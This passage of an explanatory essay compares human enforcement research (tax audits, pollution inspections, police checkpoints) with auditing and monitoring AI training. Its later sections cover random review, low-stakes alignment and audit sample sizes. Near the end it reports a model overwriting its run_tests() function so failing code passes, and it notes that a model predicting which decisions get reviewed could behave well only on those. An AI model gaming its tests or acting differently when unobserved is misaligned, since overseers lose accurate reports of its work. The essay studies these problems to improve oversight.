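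Other studies also found that the stated audit probability made little difference. In a German experiment on a church tax, letters that gave the probability as 10%, 20% or 50% had statistically indistinguishable effects. The Danish letters raised reported income more when they stated a higher probability, but Bergolo and colleagues note that moving from 50% to 100% added only 0.025% to total reported income. Taxpayers could have changed little of that total, since third parties had already reported most of it.

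### Alarm as an explanation

Bergolo and colleagues favor a psychological theory in which audits protect tax revenue by frightening taxpayers. A frightened person reacts to the bad outcome itself and gives little thought to its probability, a tendency psychologists call probability neglect.

They considered two other explanations. The letter might have reminded firms of a risk they had forgotten, but the effect of a reminder should fade quickly, and a reminder of high odds should have a larger effect than a reminder of low ones. Alternatively, whoever opened the letter might not have decided what to declare. That is unlikely because three-quarters of the firms had five employees or fewer, and it would not explain why the letters worked at all.

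The evidence for fear as the explanation is mostly indirect, because the experiment did not measure fear. In laboratory tax games, emotional arousal predicts how much people evade, and in one American survey 61% of taxpayers said fear of an audit influenced them. However, the letter about public services added nothing about audits and still raised payments by 5.1% in the first year, so much of the 7.0% increase could come from any pointed official letter about evasion. The audit letters stand out mainly in the second year, when the effect of the audit statistics was no longer statistically significant.

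Beliefs about penalties do matter in some settings. In the laboratory study *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes* (2021), people lied less when they knew only the minimum fine than when they knew the full range. The researchers linked this result to the fine people expected to receive.

### Learning about fines from experience

Most people learn about enforcement from what happens to them and to others, rather than from a letter stating the odds. Among the Uruguayan owners without audit information, those whose firms had recently been audited put the chance of an audit at 63.9%, compared with 38.1% for the rest.

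Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues studied this kind of learning in four experiments with 816 students and online participants (*Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, 2021). Participants could repeatedly earn more money by reporting a false result. According to Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence*, nobody checked the answers in the first stage. In the second stage, participants knew that the experimenters would check a random sample and fine them for each false answer found. One group faced frequent checks with small fines and the other faced rare checks with large fines, but the expected fine per violation was the same.

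Frequent small fines reduced violations more in every experiment. The advantage was largest among people who had cheated most in the unchecked stage, and it persisted when participants knew the size of the fine in advance. The advantage grew as checks became rarer and disappeared when checks were moderately likely. When fewer than 10% of violations led to enforcement, raising that rate by a few percentage points drastically reduced violations.

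Becker's theory fits this result only if the participants liked risk. But the same people can seem to avoid risk or to seek it, depending on how they learn the odds. Erev and Marx (2023) review the evidence in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*. When a classic study described the choice in words, 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, which suggests that they gave the rare loss too much weight. People who learn from outcomes tend to give rare events too little weight. In another experiment, participants chose repeatedly between a certain 2 and a gamble with the same average value, which paid 101 with a probability of 1% and 1 otherwise. When they had only the description, they chose the gamble 55% of the time. Once they began to see results, the share fell to 41%, although they already knew the odds.

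Erev and Marx's explanation is that people base each decision on a small sample of similar past experiences. If each violation is penalized with probability p, a sample of k violations contains no penalty with probability (1 − p)^k, which is high when p is low. Suppose a violation gains 1 point. Under a policy of frequent fines, half of all violations bring a fine of 3 points, and under a policy of rare fines, one in twenty brings a fine of 30. Either way, a violation loses half a point on average. Under the policy of rare fines, someone who recalls five past violations at random will recall no fines 77% of the time, and violations will seem to go unpunished. Under the policy of frequent fines, at least two of the five will have brought a fine 81% of the time, enough to make violating look like a mistake. Making the rare fine larger would not help, because its size has no effect on samples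 that do not include it.

Technion Canada describes the process as forgetting, in which the deterrent effect of a heavy punishment soon wears off, but the laboratory evidence suggests something less simple. After a rare loss, participants were least likely to avoid the risky option about three rounds later and most likely to avoid it 11 to 16 rounds later. Erev and Marx argue that people look for past situations that resemble the present one. Few situations resemble the moments just after a loss, so people then have even fewer past cases to draw on.

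Field evidence also tends to favor frequent enforcement over higher penalties. In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned households in Fresno, California, to different fines for breaking water-conservation rules and to enforcement by either inspectors or smart meters. The meters raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14% and reduced violations by 17%, a modest reduction for such a large increase in punishment. Higher fines had little effect. Complaints also rose twelvefold under the meters, and the automated program ended as a result. *Regulation enforcement*, a study of mines from 2004 to 2009, found that higher penalties did not improve safety at the existing inspection rate. More inspections reduced accidents significantly, but the higher penalties were already in place, so the study does not show what more inspections would have achieved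 alone.

Severe penalties might still work indirectly if people took them as a sign of strict checking. In an experiment by Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), enforcers chose higher detection probabilities when sanctions were higher, but potential offenders estimated about the same chance of detection however severe the sanction was.

### What carries over to a trained model

All of these experiments had human subjects, so the comparison with training is an inference from how training updates work. A letter that alarmed Uruguayan firms raised their tax payments without any additional audits, but announcing more audits does not change a training update. A warning in the prompt is different, because the model reads it. Uruguay's tax authority may also have benefited from firms overestimating the audit rate. A developer cannot benefit in this way in ordinary training, because corrections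 arrive at the true rate.

The difficulty of learning from rare penalties does carry over, for a different reason. A person who consults five memories leaves out most of what has happened. Training has no such habit, and inverse-propensity weighting can make the correction right on average. The trouble is the noise around that average. Suppose every hack should lose an amount Δ of reward, so that each caught hack loses Δ/p. Over n hacks with independent audits, the standard deviation of the average correction, as a fraction of Δ, is

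√((1 − p)/(np)).

Reducing this to 10% takes 100 hacks at an audit rate of 50%, 900 at 10% and 9,900 at 1%. When hacks are uncommon, 9,900 of them may take many batches to appear. For the same average correction, frequent mild penalties therefore give steadier training than rare severe ones.

More experience barely helps a person who still relies on only five memories. In training, the error shrinks as hacks accumulate, so a developer with a low audit rate could take smaller steps. This would slow training but let the corrections average out before the policy changes much.

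## Factory inspections and police checkpoints in India

Two randomized trials in India tested ways for an agency with a fixed number of checks to decide where to make them. In Gujarat, a pollution regulator doubled the inspection rate by adding factory inspections at random, but this achieved much less than one would expect from the increase. That result favors targeting likely offenders. In Rajasthan, police who always held sobriety checkpoints at the best spot in their area did worse than police who rotated among three spots, which favors being hard to predict.

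### Random inspections in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board can order a plant to close and can cut off its water or electricity, but its inspectors visit rarely. In 2008 the plants in the trial received 1.2 inspections on average, and about 40% of them received fewer than the rules prescribed. The board took pollution readings at about two plants in five, and roughly 85% of those had at least one reading above the legal limit.

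*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the board that began in August 2009 and covered 960 plants. The board doubled its inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of the plants, but officials could not choose where the extra visits went. In the other half, officials kept choosing which plants to visit.

At the end of the study, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Among comparison plants, 61% of readings were within the limit. The additional inspections raised that share by 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the gain could be due to chance. According to Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), the share of readings below five times the limit rose by only 0.3 percentage points, and average pollution barely changed. The plants that reduced their pollution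 were probably already close to the limit, while the worst polluters continued as before.

Shortly before these measurements, the board also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their emission limits. Unlike the tax letters in Uruguay, it had no significant effect. The plants had little time to respond, and cutting emissions is harder than declaring more tax. New abatement equipment cost $17,000 on average.

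The results were probably weak because random visits turned up fewer extreme violators, the plants the board is most likely to pursue, than the visits officials chose. At any given stage of a case, the board took no further action about 85% of the time if the latest reading was within the limit, and about 70% if it was more than five times the limit. The board does not seem to have ignored what the additional inspections found. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the treatment group, and Duflo and colleagues found no sign that they handled those reports differently.

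When the board does act, it can be persistent. It inspected one plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed equipment within weeks, but after two more inspections the board ordered it to close again in May. The board withdrew the order in June, after the plant changed its production process.

### What the regulator's discretion was worth

The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way of choosing them. No group of plants received additional inspections that officials could direct as they liked, so the comparison alone cannot show how much the loss of discretion mattered. Duflo and colleagues used a model to separate the two changes. In the model, the regulator observes part of what makes a plant dirty and decides how many inspections, I, the plant will get in a year. The plant decides whether to run its pollution controls,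 which costs c. It runs them if

I × (V_dirty − V_clean) > c,

where V_dirty and V_clean are the costs a plant can expect after an inspection that finds it dirty or clean. This is the deterrence condition again, with inspections per year in place of the audit rate.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that when the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, half of them receive fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. In simulations with their model, the inspections officials choose cause three times as much abatement as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, including its assumption that plants correctly foresee how often inspectors will come.

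Officials knew things about plants' pollution that were not in their files. The researchers' final readings, which the board never received, predicted where inspectors went over the following year. Comparison plants with readings above five times the limit received 0.67 more inspections than compliant plants, against an average of 1.4. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for the board's recent readings. Still, the estimates in the supplement imply that the board could observe only about 1.6% of the variation in pollution among otherwise similar plants.

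That seems too little knowledge to triple the effect of an inspection, so concentrating inspections on fewer plants probably accounts for part of the gain. Suppose that running the controls costs a plant $6,000 a year and that being clean saves it $2,000 per inspection. Cleaning up is then worthwhile only if the plant gets more than three inspections a year. If the regulator spreads 200 inspections evenly over 100 plants, each gets two and none cleans up. If it inspects 50 plants four times each, those 50 clean up. This works even if the regulator picks the 50 at random, as long as those plants know they were picked.

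Duflo and colleagues' simulations of ideal targeting fit this account. They calculated how a regulator should distribute an average of 1.47 inspections per plant if it could observe 15%, 30% or 60% of the variation in pollution. The less it could observe, the more it should concentrate inspections on the plants that looked dirtiest. A better-informed regulator can trust its judgment that a plant is moderately dirty, so it can spread inspections more widely and reach plants that could clean up cheaply.

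### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

Unlike a factory, which cannot easily move when inspectors start watching it, a drunk driver can avoid a checkpoint by taking another road. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) studies a campaign against drunk driving in Rajasthan, where police had almost never checked drivers for alcohol. Surveyors visited comparison areas on 925 nights and saw only seven checkpoints.

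The trial ran in 2010 and 2011 and covered 223 police stations, 76 of them in the comparison group. Before the random assignment, police chiefs ranked the three best places in their areas to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held their checkpoints at the top-ranked place, on the best day of the week. Others rotated among all three places on random days. Stations planned one to three checkpoints a week, from 7 to 10 p.m., for one to three months. They held about 63% of the planned checkpoints. Police impounded the vehicles of the drunk drivers they caught, and the usual fine was 2,000 rupees, or about $50.

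Over the campaign and the following 90 days, rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 35% and night deaths by 36%. For fixed checkpoints the estimated reductions were 8% and 22%, and neither was statistically significant. The difference between the two strategies is clear for accidents but could easily be chance for deaths, which were rarer. (The paper's abstract credits rotating checkpoints with reductions of 17% and 25%, but in the body these are the figures for both strategies together.)

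The accident figures cover each station's whole area, so they include accidents involving drivers who switched to other local roads. But some drivers may have shifted to other times of day. J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, reports in its summary *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* that daytime accidents rose by nearly 10% where checkpoints rotated, probably because some people drank earlier. Banerjee and colleagues (2024) estimate a rise of about 6%, which is not statistically significant. But most accidents happen by day, so if the rise was real, it canceled almost half of the nighttime reduction.

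### How drivers adapted

Police caught an average of 1.3 drunk drivers and motorcyclists per checkpoint. Each additional checkpoint per week lowered that number by about 0.5 at stations with fixed checkpoints, but did not lower it at stations that rotated their checkpoints. The stations with rotating checkpoints spent much of their time at places their own chiefs considered worse. They still caught about 10% more drunk drivers, although that difference could be due to chance.

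Accidents did not clearly fall around the fixed checkpoints, as they should have if police were catching fewer drunk drivers because fewer people were driving drunk. An agency that judges its work by the number of offenders it catches cannot tell whether a drop in that number means people are obeying the law or avoiding its checks.

Sober drivers seem to have avoided the checkpoints too. At two checkpoints a week, traffic on the top-ranked road fell by roughly a quarter to a third, but drunk drivers probably made up only 2% to 3% of it. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that unlicensed drivers may have been avoiding the police, or that people disliked the delays.

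It is harder to say where the drunk drivers went. In the week after the campaign, police held one last checkpoint on the second-ranked road, the obvious alternative. In areas where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in comparison areas. They caught 32% fewer where checkpoints had stayed on the top-ranked road, even though the second road had had no checkpoints during the campaign. The 32% estimate is imprecise, but when the researchers allowed the effect to fade over time, they found a clear initial drop that lasted about 39 days.

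Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a multi-armed bandit model, in which people choose repeatedly among options and learn each option's payoff only by trying it. Each night a driver picks one of three roads or stays home, then revises his beliefs according to whether he meets the police. A driver who meets a checkpoint on the first road learns that a campaign is under way and suspects that the second road is risky too. But drivers expected few checks on the third road, and in the simulations of fixed checkpoints they soon try it, find no police and keep using it. The researchers report no counts from the third road in those areas, so drivers' use of it there is an inference from the model.

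They also used the model to find the best way to spend 20 checkpoints over at most 120 days.

| What drivers know at the start | Best length | Share of checkpoints on the top-ranked road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the campaign | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| That a campaign has begun | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| How police usually run campaigns, but not when one begins | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
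| How police run campaigns and that one has begun | Over 22 days | 5% to 95% | 100% |

Drivers who have never seen a checkpoint campaign have to learn about each road separately, so police need to appear on all of them over a long period. But drivers who know the usual pattern only need to learn that a campaign has started, and police can spread that news fastest on the road with the most drunk driving. Some checkpoints still have to go elsewhere, or experienced drivers would know that they wouldn't be caught on the other roads.

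The percentages are less reliable than their order because they depend on an estimate of how much drivers dread a checkpoint. The estimate is so high that even a tiny risk of meeting one would keep drivers home, but its standard error is almost as large as the estimate itself.

### When to concentrate checks

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) used speeding to study a dispute about schools. A test can cover only part of a subject, so teachers who announce its contents encourage students to ignore the rest. Police face the same choice when deciding whether to tell drivers where the patrols are.

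In a simple example, speeding on a 100-mile road is worth $5 a mile to every driver, each patrol covers one mile, and anyone who speeds past a patrol pays $100. If police hide n patrols at random, the expected fine is n dollars a mile, and drivers obey everywhere once n exceeds 5. If police announce the locations, drivers obey on those n miles and speed on the others. The table shows how many miles are free of speeding under these two strategies and under a mixture of them.

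| Patrols | Hidden anywhere | At announced places | Hidden within an announced stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 79 |
| 6 | 100 | 6 | 100 |

Hiding the patrols works far better when there are six of them. With only four, the expected fine falls to $4 a mile, which is too low to deter anyone, so it is better to announce where they are and at least prevent speeding on those four miles. Lazear concluded that incentives should be concentrated on people who find compliance difficult. Students who struggle to learn should therefore know exactly what the test requires, because the possibility of being tested on anything may not persuade them to study at all.

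The mixed strategy works much better than either extreme when patrols are scarce. If police announce that the four patrols are somewhere on a particular 79-mile stretch, the expected fine there is $100 × 4/79, or $5.06 a mile, and drivers obey along all of it.

Police can also concentrate their patrols in time. With a budget that averages four patrols a day, they could send out six on two days out of three and none on the third. If drivers know which days are which, everyone obeys two-thirds of the time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that such crackdowns can be part of the best policing strategy, and they found support for this in Belgian traffic data.

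The advantage of concentration shrinks when some drivers are easy to deter. Let F(x) be the share of drivers who gain less than x per mile from speeding, p the chance that a given mile has a patrol, and K the fine. Hidden patrols deter a share F(pK) of drivers on every mile. Announced patrols deter a share F(K), but only on a fraction p of the road. Hiding them is therefore better when

F(pK) > p × F(K).

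Suppose half the drivers gain $1 a mile from speeding and half gain $5. Two hidden patrols make the expected fine $2 a mile, which deters the first half everywhere. This prevents as much speeding as stopping all drivers from speeding on 50 miles of the road, whereas two announced patrols stop speeding on only two miles. Announcing where the patrols are prevents more speeding only if hidden patrols would deter almost no one.

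These calculations all assume that a driver who slows down on one mile does not speed more on another. A similar assumption roughly holds for factories, since running the pollution controls at one plant does not make the next plant dirtier. In Rajasthan, however, the offense lasted for a whole journey, and drivers could avoid a checkpoint by taking another road. A predictable checkpoint then deters only drivers who find the detour too much trouble.

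Rotation kept most of the benefit of local knowledge, because police chiefs chose the three places and only the choice among them each night was random. This resembles hiding patrols within a known stretch of road that is long enough to include the likely detours. How many places need to be in the rotation depends on what offenders can switch to, and the same reasoning applies when a tax agency chooses returns to examine or a developer concentrates audits within a training batch.

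## Reviewing a small random sample of an AI system's decisions

Rotating checkpoints outperformed fixed ones in Rajasthan partly because drivers could not tell where the police would be. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using chance in a similar way to supervise AI systems. A person would review a tiny random sample of a system's decisions, and the system would learn from those reviews to predict how the person would have judged the rest.

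### A human in the counterfactual loop

People usually discuss three ways of supervising an autonomous system. It can act alone, do what a human tells it, or act while a human watches and overrides it when necessary. Christiano's essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, which appears on Arbital, adds a fourth, in which the system rarely consults a human and otherwise does what it thinks the human would have told it to do.

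Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin, which in Christiano's example comes up heads 0.001% of the time. A person receives the relevant context and gives feedback only if the coin comes up heads, possibly long after the system has acted. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads.

If 0.001% of decisions are reviewed, a system that makes a million decisions a day needs about ten reviews a day. The reviewer can spend an hour on a choice that the machine made in a fraction of a second, and one person can oversee many machines. The reviewer could also be a group, even a whole electorate. Christiano argued against lowering the probability of review to zero because reviewers need some practice to remember what they are doing, and the system needs examples to predict their judgments well. A sophisticated system might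 need few examples, since it could infer much of what reviewers want from other information, just as a mover who is asked to be careful with the boxes can infer that he shouldn't drop them.

Under the deterrence condition, an audit rate of 0.001% would require a penalty about 100,000 times the gain from a violation. Christiano's proposal avoids this because an unreviewed decision earns no reward. The penalties for the few caught hacks therefore don't have to outweigh rewards for other hacks, as they do when a weak verifier scores every episode. But the system depends on a handful of reviews to guide a very large number of decisions.

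### What the coin guarantees

Let x be the situation the system faces, y its decision, and z = 1 if a person reviews the decision. If the coin is independent of both x and y, then

P(x, y | z = 1) = P(x, y | z = 0).

Reviewed and unreviewed decisions therefore have the same distribution, so their averages differ only by chance. If reviewers would reject 2% of the decisions they see, they would also reject about 2% of the others. Ordinary training data may have a different distribution, because developers may have collected it last year or in a laboratory. If reviews continue while the system is in use, the sample also reflects changes in what users ask for. A new kind of request appears in the sample in proportion to how often users make it.

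One way to ensure this independence is to flip the coin after the system has committed to an answer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes a later description by Christiano that presents the idea this way. The result of the flip must also be unpredictable, since a model that could predict which decisions a person would review might behave well only on those.

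The argument also depends on how good the predictor is. If it is very good, any failure is either a rare prediction error or something a human overseer would also have allowed. A weak predictor makes mistakes that a human would have caught, and random selection only ensures that these mistakes are as common among reviewed decisions as among the rest. Christiano pointed out that developers can measure the predictor's accuracy in some cases by recording the context of a decision and comparing the system's prediction with what people conclude after long deliberation.

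The reviewer's answer must not depend on the system's output, either. Suppose a widely trusted system predicts that a company's shares will fall by evening. Investors sell, the shares fall, and the prediction is scored as correct. Hiding the output until someone has recorded the true outcome removes the incentive for such self-fulfilling predictions. One commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles* pointed out that this can fail if several groups run similar systems and each randomly decides when to hide its own system's output. One system's output may be hidden while the others' predictions are still moving the market, so each system can learn from the effects of the others' predictions.

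### The low-stakes condition

Reviewing a random sample is enough only if the system's average performance is what matters. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano defined a situation as low-stakes when people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, it is acceptable for a system to do badly on unfamiliar cases for a while, because developers can retrain it on those cases before the losses add up.

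His formal version compares the system with an aligned model, one that makes the decisions its users would want. It uses these quantities:

- T is the number of decisions.
- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned model at every later step.
- ρ is the most that the choice of a single output can change U[t].
- k is the delay in training. Developers can train on all data up to step t before the system makes decision t + k.

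The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of the aligned model's, where O means "up to a constant factor."

The derivation starts from a system that is aligned at every step and replaces its decisions with the real ones, one at a time. Because U[t] assumes aligned behavior after step t, each replacement adds U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) to the total shortfall, where y\*[t] is the aligned model's output. If a developer could measure these differences exactly, training would be an online learning problem, in which a learner improves while making decisions that already count. For convex losses, whose graphs are bowl-shaped, standard gradient descent keeps such a sum to the order of √T.

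Suppose a single decision can lose at most $1 and retraining takes 100 decisions. Without the constant, the bound for a million decisions is $1 × 100 × 1,000 = $100,000, or ten cents per decision. For 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or one cent per decision. The bound per decision falls because the total bound grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

The bound does not help when one decision can be catastrophic. If a single output could destroy everything of value, ρ would equal the total value at stake, and the permitted loss of ρk√T would be at least that large however long the system ran. Retraining also works only if people can still do it, so Christiano's condition excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from humans. He treats catastrophes as a separate part of the problem. Even when each decision has low stakes, things could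 still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the √T bound is unproved for the systems people train. Christiano expects something similar to hold if training can find the aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compute U. One reply to the post objected that retraining spares the AI system from generalizing far beyond its experience only by requiring the training signal to generalize instead. Reviewers must correctly judge each new kind of decision. If they mistake a new hack for good work, sampling more decisions only leads them to approve it more often. A later comment on the post argued that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, but it offered no evidence that reviewers can judge unfamiliar cases, so the objection seems to me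 to stand.

### How many labels a learner needs

Researchers in learning theory had already studied how well a learner can do when it rarely sees the right answer. In label-efficient prediction, a forecaster predicts the next element of a sequence n times but may ask for the true value only m times. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, found how closely such a forecaster can match the best fixed predictor in hindsight. With N predictors to choose from, the excess error per prediction is of the order of

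√(ln N / m).

They also proved a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method does better by more than a constant factor.

The number of predictions, n, does not appear in the formula. With 100 predictors and 1,000 labels, the excess error is about 7 percentage points whether the forecaster makes ten thousand predictions or ten billion. The usual method is to request labels at random and apply inverse-propensity weighting to the observed errors.

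The excess error can even shrink to zero in the long run with very few labels. According to the conference version, *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), it is enough to request labels at a rate on the order of (ln n)(ln ln n)²/n, where n is the number of predictions. Ignoring the constant, that is about 95 labels for a million predictions and 190 for a billion. However, the guarantee applies only as n grows without bound, and the error would still be large with so few labels.

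Consulting someone before a decision can reduce losses more than reviewing it afterward. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies queries that reveal the best action in time for the learner to take it. With 100,000 queries over a million decisions, the bound on total excess loss, ignoring logarithmic factors, falls from about 3,200 with review afterward to about 100 with consultation beforehand. The learner gains information from each query and also takes the best action at that step, which offsets errors elsewhere.

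These results count labels but assign them no cost. In active reinforcement learning, the learner incurs a cost c each time it observes a reward, and it tries to maximize total reward minus total cost. Rewards it does not observe still count toward the total. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) begins with bandit problems, like the choice of road that Rajasthan's drivers faced. Over n rounds, the worst-case loss compared with always choosing the best option grows as n^(2/3), or as n^(1/2) if observation has no cost. For a million rounds, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and n^(1/2) is 1,000.

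This is because a learner needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell apart two options whose averages differ by Δ, while choosing the worse one in all n rounds loses nΔ. If each observation adds a fixed loss, learning loses about 1/Δ² in total, which equals nΔ when Δ is about n^(−1/3), for a loss of about n^(2/3). If observing adds no loss of its own, each trial of the worse option loses only Δ, so learning loses about 1/Δ in total. That equals nΔ when Δ is about n^(−1/2), for a loss of about n^(1/2).

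The best plan in this setting is to request observations early and then stop for good, because an observation that isn't worth its cost now will be worth even less in the next round, when the learner has the same information and less time to use it. A learner that considers only the value of the next observation tends to stop too soon, because one more result rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues' rule instead estimates how many observations it would take to change the choice and compares their total cost with the loss from choosing wrongly.

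Developers should not copy the plan to stop reviewing. It depends on payoffs staying the same, but a model in training changes with every update, and a hack may first appear long after early reviews found no problems.

A result that applies more directly to a review budget is that learning the reward of a situation that arises whatever the learner does, such as the opening position in chess, cannot improve any choice. Krueger and colleagues tested this in an environment shaped like a long Y, where the learner chooses only at the fork. Algorithms that estimated the value of each observation did better there because they did not use observations on the stem. In a simple chain environment, the same algorithms observed rewards too often and did worse than rules that observed every state the same number of times.

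### Why an unseen reward is not zero

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for learners that see only some of their rewards and must account for the rest. The environment always generates a reward, but a separate process, called the monitor, determines whether the learner observes it. For example, if a household robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no complaint, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner were home.

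In one example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. It gets a reward of −10 for moving from B to A and 2 for moving back, while the rewards for a round trip between B and C add up to zero. The agent sees a reward only if it asks for monitoring. If it records every unseen reward as zero, it can move from B to A unmonitored and ask for monitoring on the way back, so the recorded total for each round trip is 2 when the true total is −8.

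Parisi and colleagues then trained agents on a three-by-three grid with a goal worth 1, penalty squares worth −10 and a deduction of 0.2 for monitoring. The table shows what the agents learned under three ways of handling unseen rewards.

| Treatment of an unseen reward | Learned behavior |
|---|---|
| Record it as zero | Crosses penalty squares unmonitored and asks for monitoring when it reaches the goal |
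| Skip the update | Asks for monitoring at every step, and moves at random where monitoring is off |
| Fill in the average reward seen earlier for the same action in the same place | Avoids penalties and reaches the goal without paying for monitoring |

The last method is a simple form of Christiano's predicted review. Parisi and colleagues proved that it finds the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every situation, every reward is sometimes visible, and the monitor never reports a false reward. Learning took up to twice as long as it did for an agent that saw every reward.

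When a developer trains an AI system with a weak verifier and occasional audits, the developer rewards unaudited decisions using the weak verifier's scores. Those scores are too high for reward hacks, so the developer in effect treats the lack of an audit as approval.

When a reward is never visible, the agent has no average to use in its place. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about any reward it has not observed after enough attempts. In their example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a greater treasure that the agent can never see, so the agent takes the gold. Pessimism could also keep an agent from looking for rewards that are merely hard to observe, so part of the algorithm makes it look for them first. Kazemipour and colleagues proved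 a limit on how much experience the method needs.

Real tasks have too many situations to list an average reward for each in a table, so a neural network has to estimate unseen rewards from similar cases. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tested this with a simulated plant-watering robot. When monitoring covered only the left half of a room, the robot also learned to water the plants on the right, and its reward estimates were about equally accurate in both halves.

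The researchers then put cacti in the unmonitored half and set a penalty for watering them, which the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though they looked different to the network. In a further test with unfamiliar plants, the researchers made the robot more cautious by training 500 reward models and choosing actions that scored well under the most pessimistic of ten sampled models. This cut watering of one unfamiliar type by about 80%, while the robot kept watering ordinary plants.

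Random review would have dealt with the cacti more directly. Flipping a coin to decide whether to review each action, in both halves of the room, would eventually have selected the watering of a cactus and revealed the penalty. An audit program that covers only some kinds of task likewise leaves the others unmonitored, however many audits it conducts.

### What 300 clean reviews show

Suppose a developer reviews 300 randomly chosen episodes and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is r, the probability of finding none is (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% when r is 0.99%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after n operations without a given complication, the upper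 limit on its rate is 3/n. The shortcut works for n above 30.

The size of the training run hardly affects the limit.

| Episodes in the run | Share reviewed | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 0.98% | About 98 |
| 1 million | 0.03% | 0.99% | About 9,900 |
| 10 million | 0.003% | 0.99% | About 99,000 |

Reviewers can therefore measure how common violations are even with a low audit rate, although a low rate makes deterring violations much harder. But the same sample with no violations is consistent with a thousand times as many violations in the largest run as in the smallest. If each violation does a fixed amount of harm, the larger run needs a lower violation rate to keep the total harm the same, and confirming that lower rate takes more reviews.

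The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every violation. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 2%. The limit also applies only to the average rate over the whole run. If reviews are spread evenly, the last tenth of the run receives only 30, and the limit for that part alone is about 10%. A hack the model discovered late could be fairly common by the end without appearing in the sample.

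The 1% figure is an upper limit on the violation rate, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. If a developer starts by treating all violation rates as equally likely, the expected rate after 300 clean reviews is 0.33%. It is half that, 0.17%, under another common starting assumption that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. With so little data, the starting assumption matters, and evidence from similar models may be a better basis for it than either of these.

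Rare events are much harder to detect. If one episode in a million contains a disastrous action, 300 random reviews have a 0.03% chance of including one. A run of ten million episodes would still contain about ten such actions. If each cost $10 million, they would add an average of $10 to the cost of every episode. A clean sample therefore doesn't even show that the average cost is acceptable unless something limits the harm from a single decision, as ρ does in Christiano's low-stakes condition. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is looking for ways to estimate a model's behavior from its internal structure instead of from samples. One of its rules is never to assume that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs.

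To show with 95% confidence that a violation occurs less than once in a million episodes, reviewers would need to review about three million episodes and find no violations. At fifteen minutes per episode, this would take one person 750,000 hours, or roughly 375 years of full-time work.

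## Checking every episode with an imperfect monitor

Experts can read only a tiny share of a large training run, but software can read all of it. A monitor is a fallible hack detector that is cheap enough to run on every episode. With a monitor, the chance of catching a hack depends on the monitor's accuracy rather than on how many episodes a developer can pay to have checked. A monitor can also flag episodes that contain no hack.

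### A coding task with a loophole

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests monitors on the programming task from Li and colleagues' experiments, in which the model can replace the function that tests its code. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 medium and hard programming exercises from LeetCode. At the start, about 20% of its attempts were correct. A response earned 3 points if it passed every test and another 0.5 if its code compiled.

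The prompt includes the function name run_tests() but not the fact that the model can replace the function. Some responses define a version that does nothing. Others print results without checking them, or include tests that match their own wrong answers. The researchers count a response as a hack if it passes its own tests but fails the real ones.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of responses, or about one response every four training steps at 256 responses per step. But a successful hack earned 3.5 points when most responses earned 0.5 or less, so training quickly reinforced hacking. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, published in December 2025, hacking rose sharply within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model hacked in about 79% of its responses to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also overwrote the test function.

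### Penalties and screening

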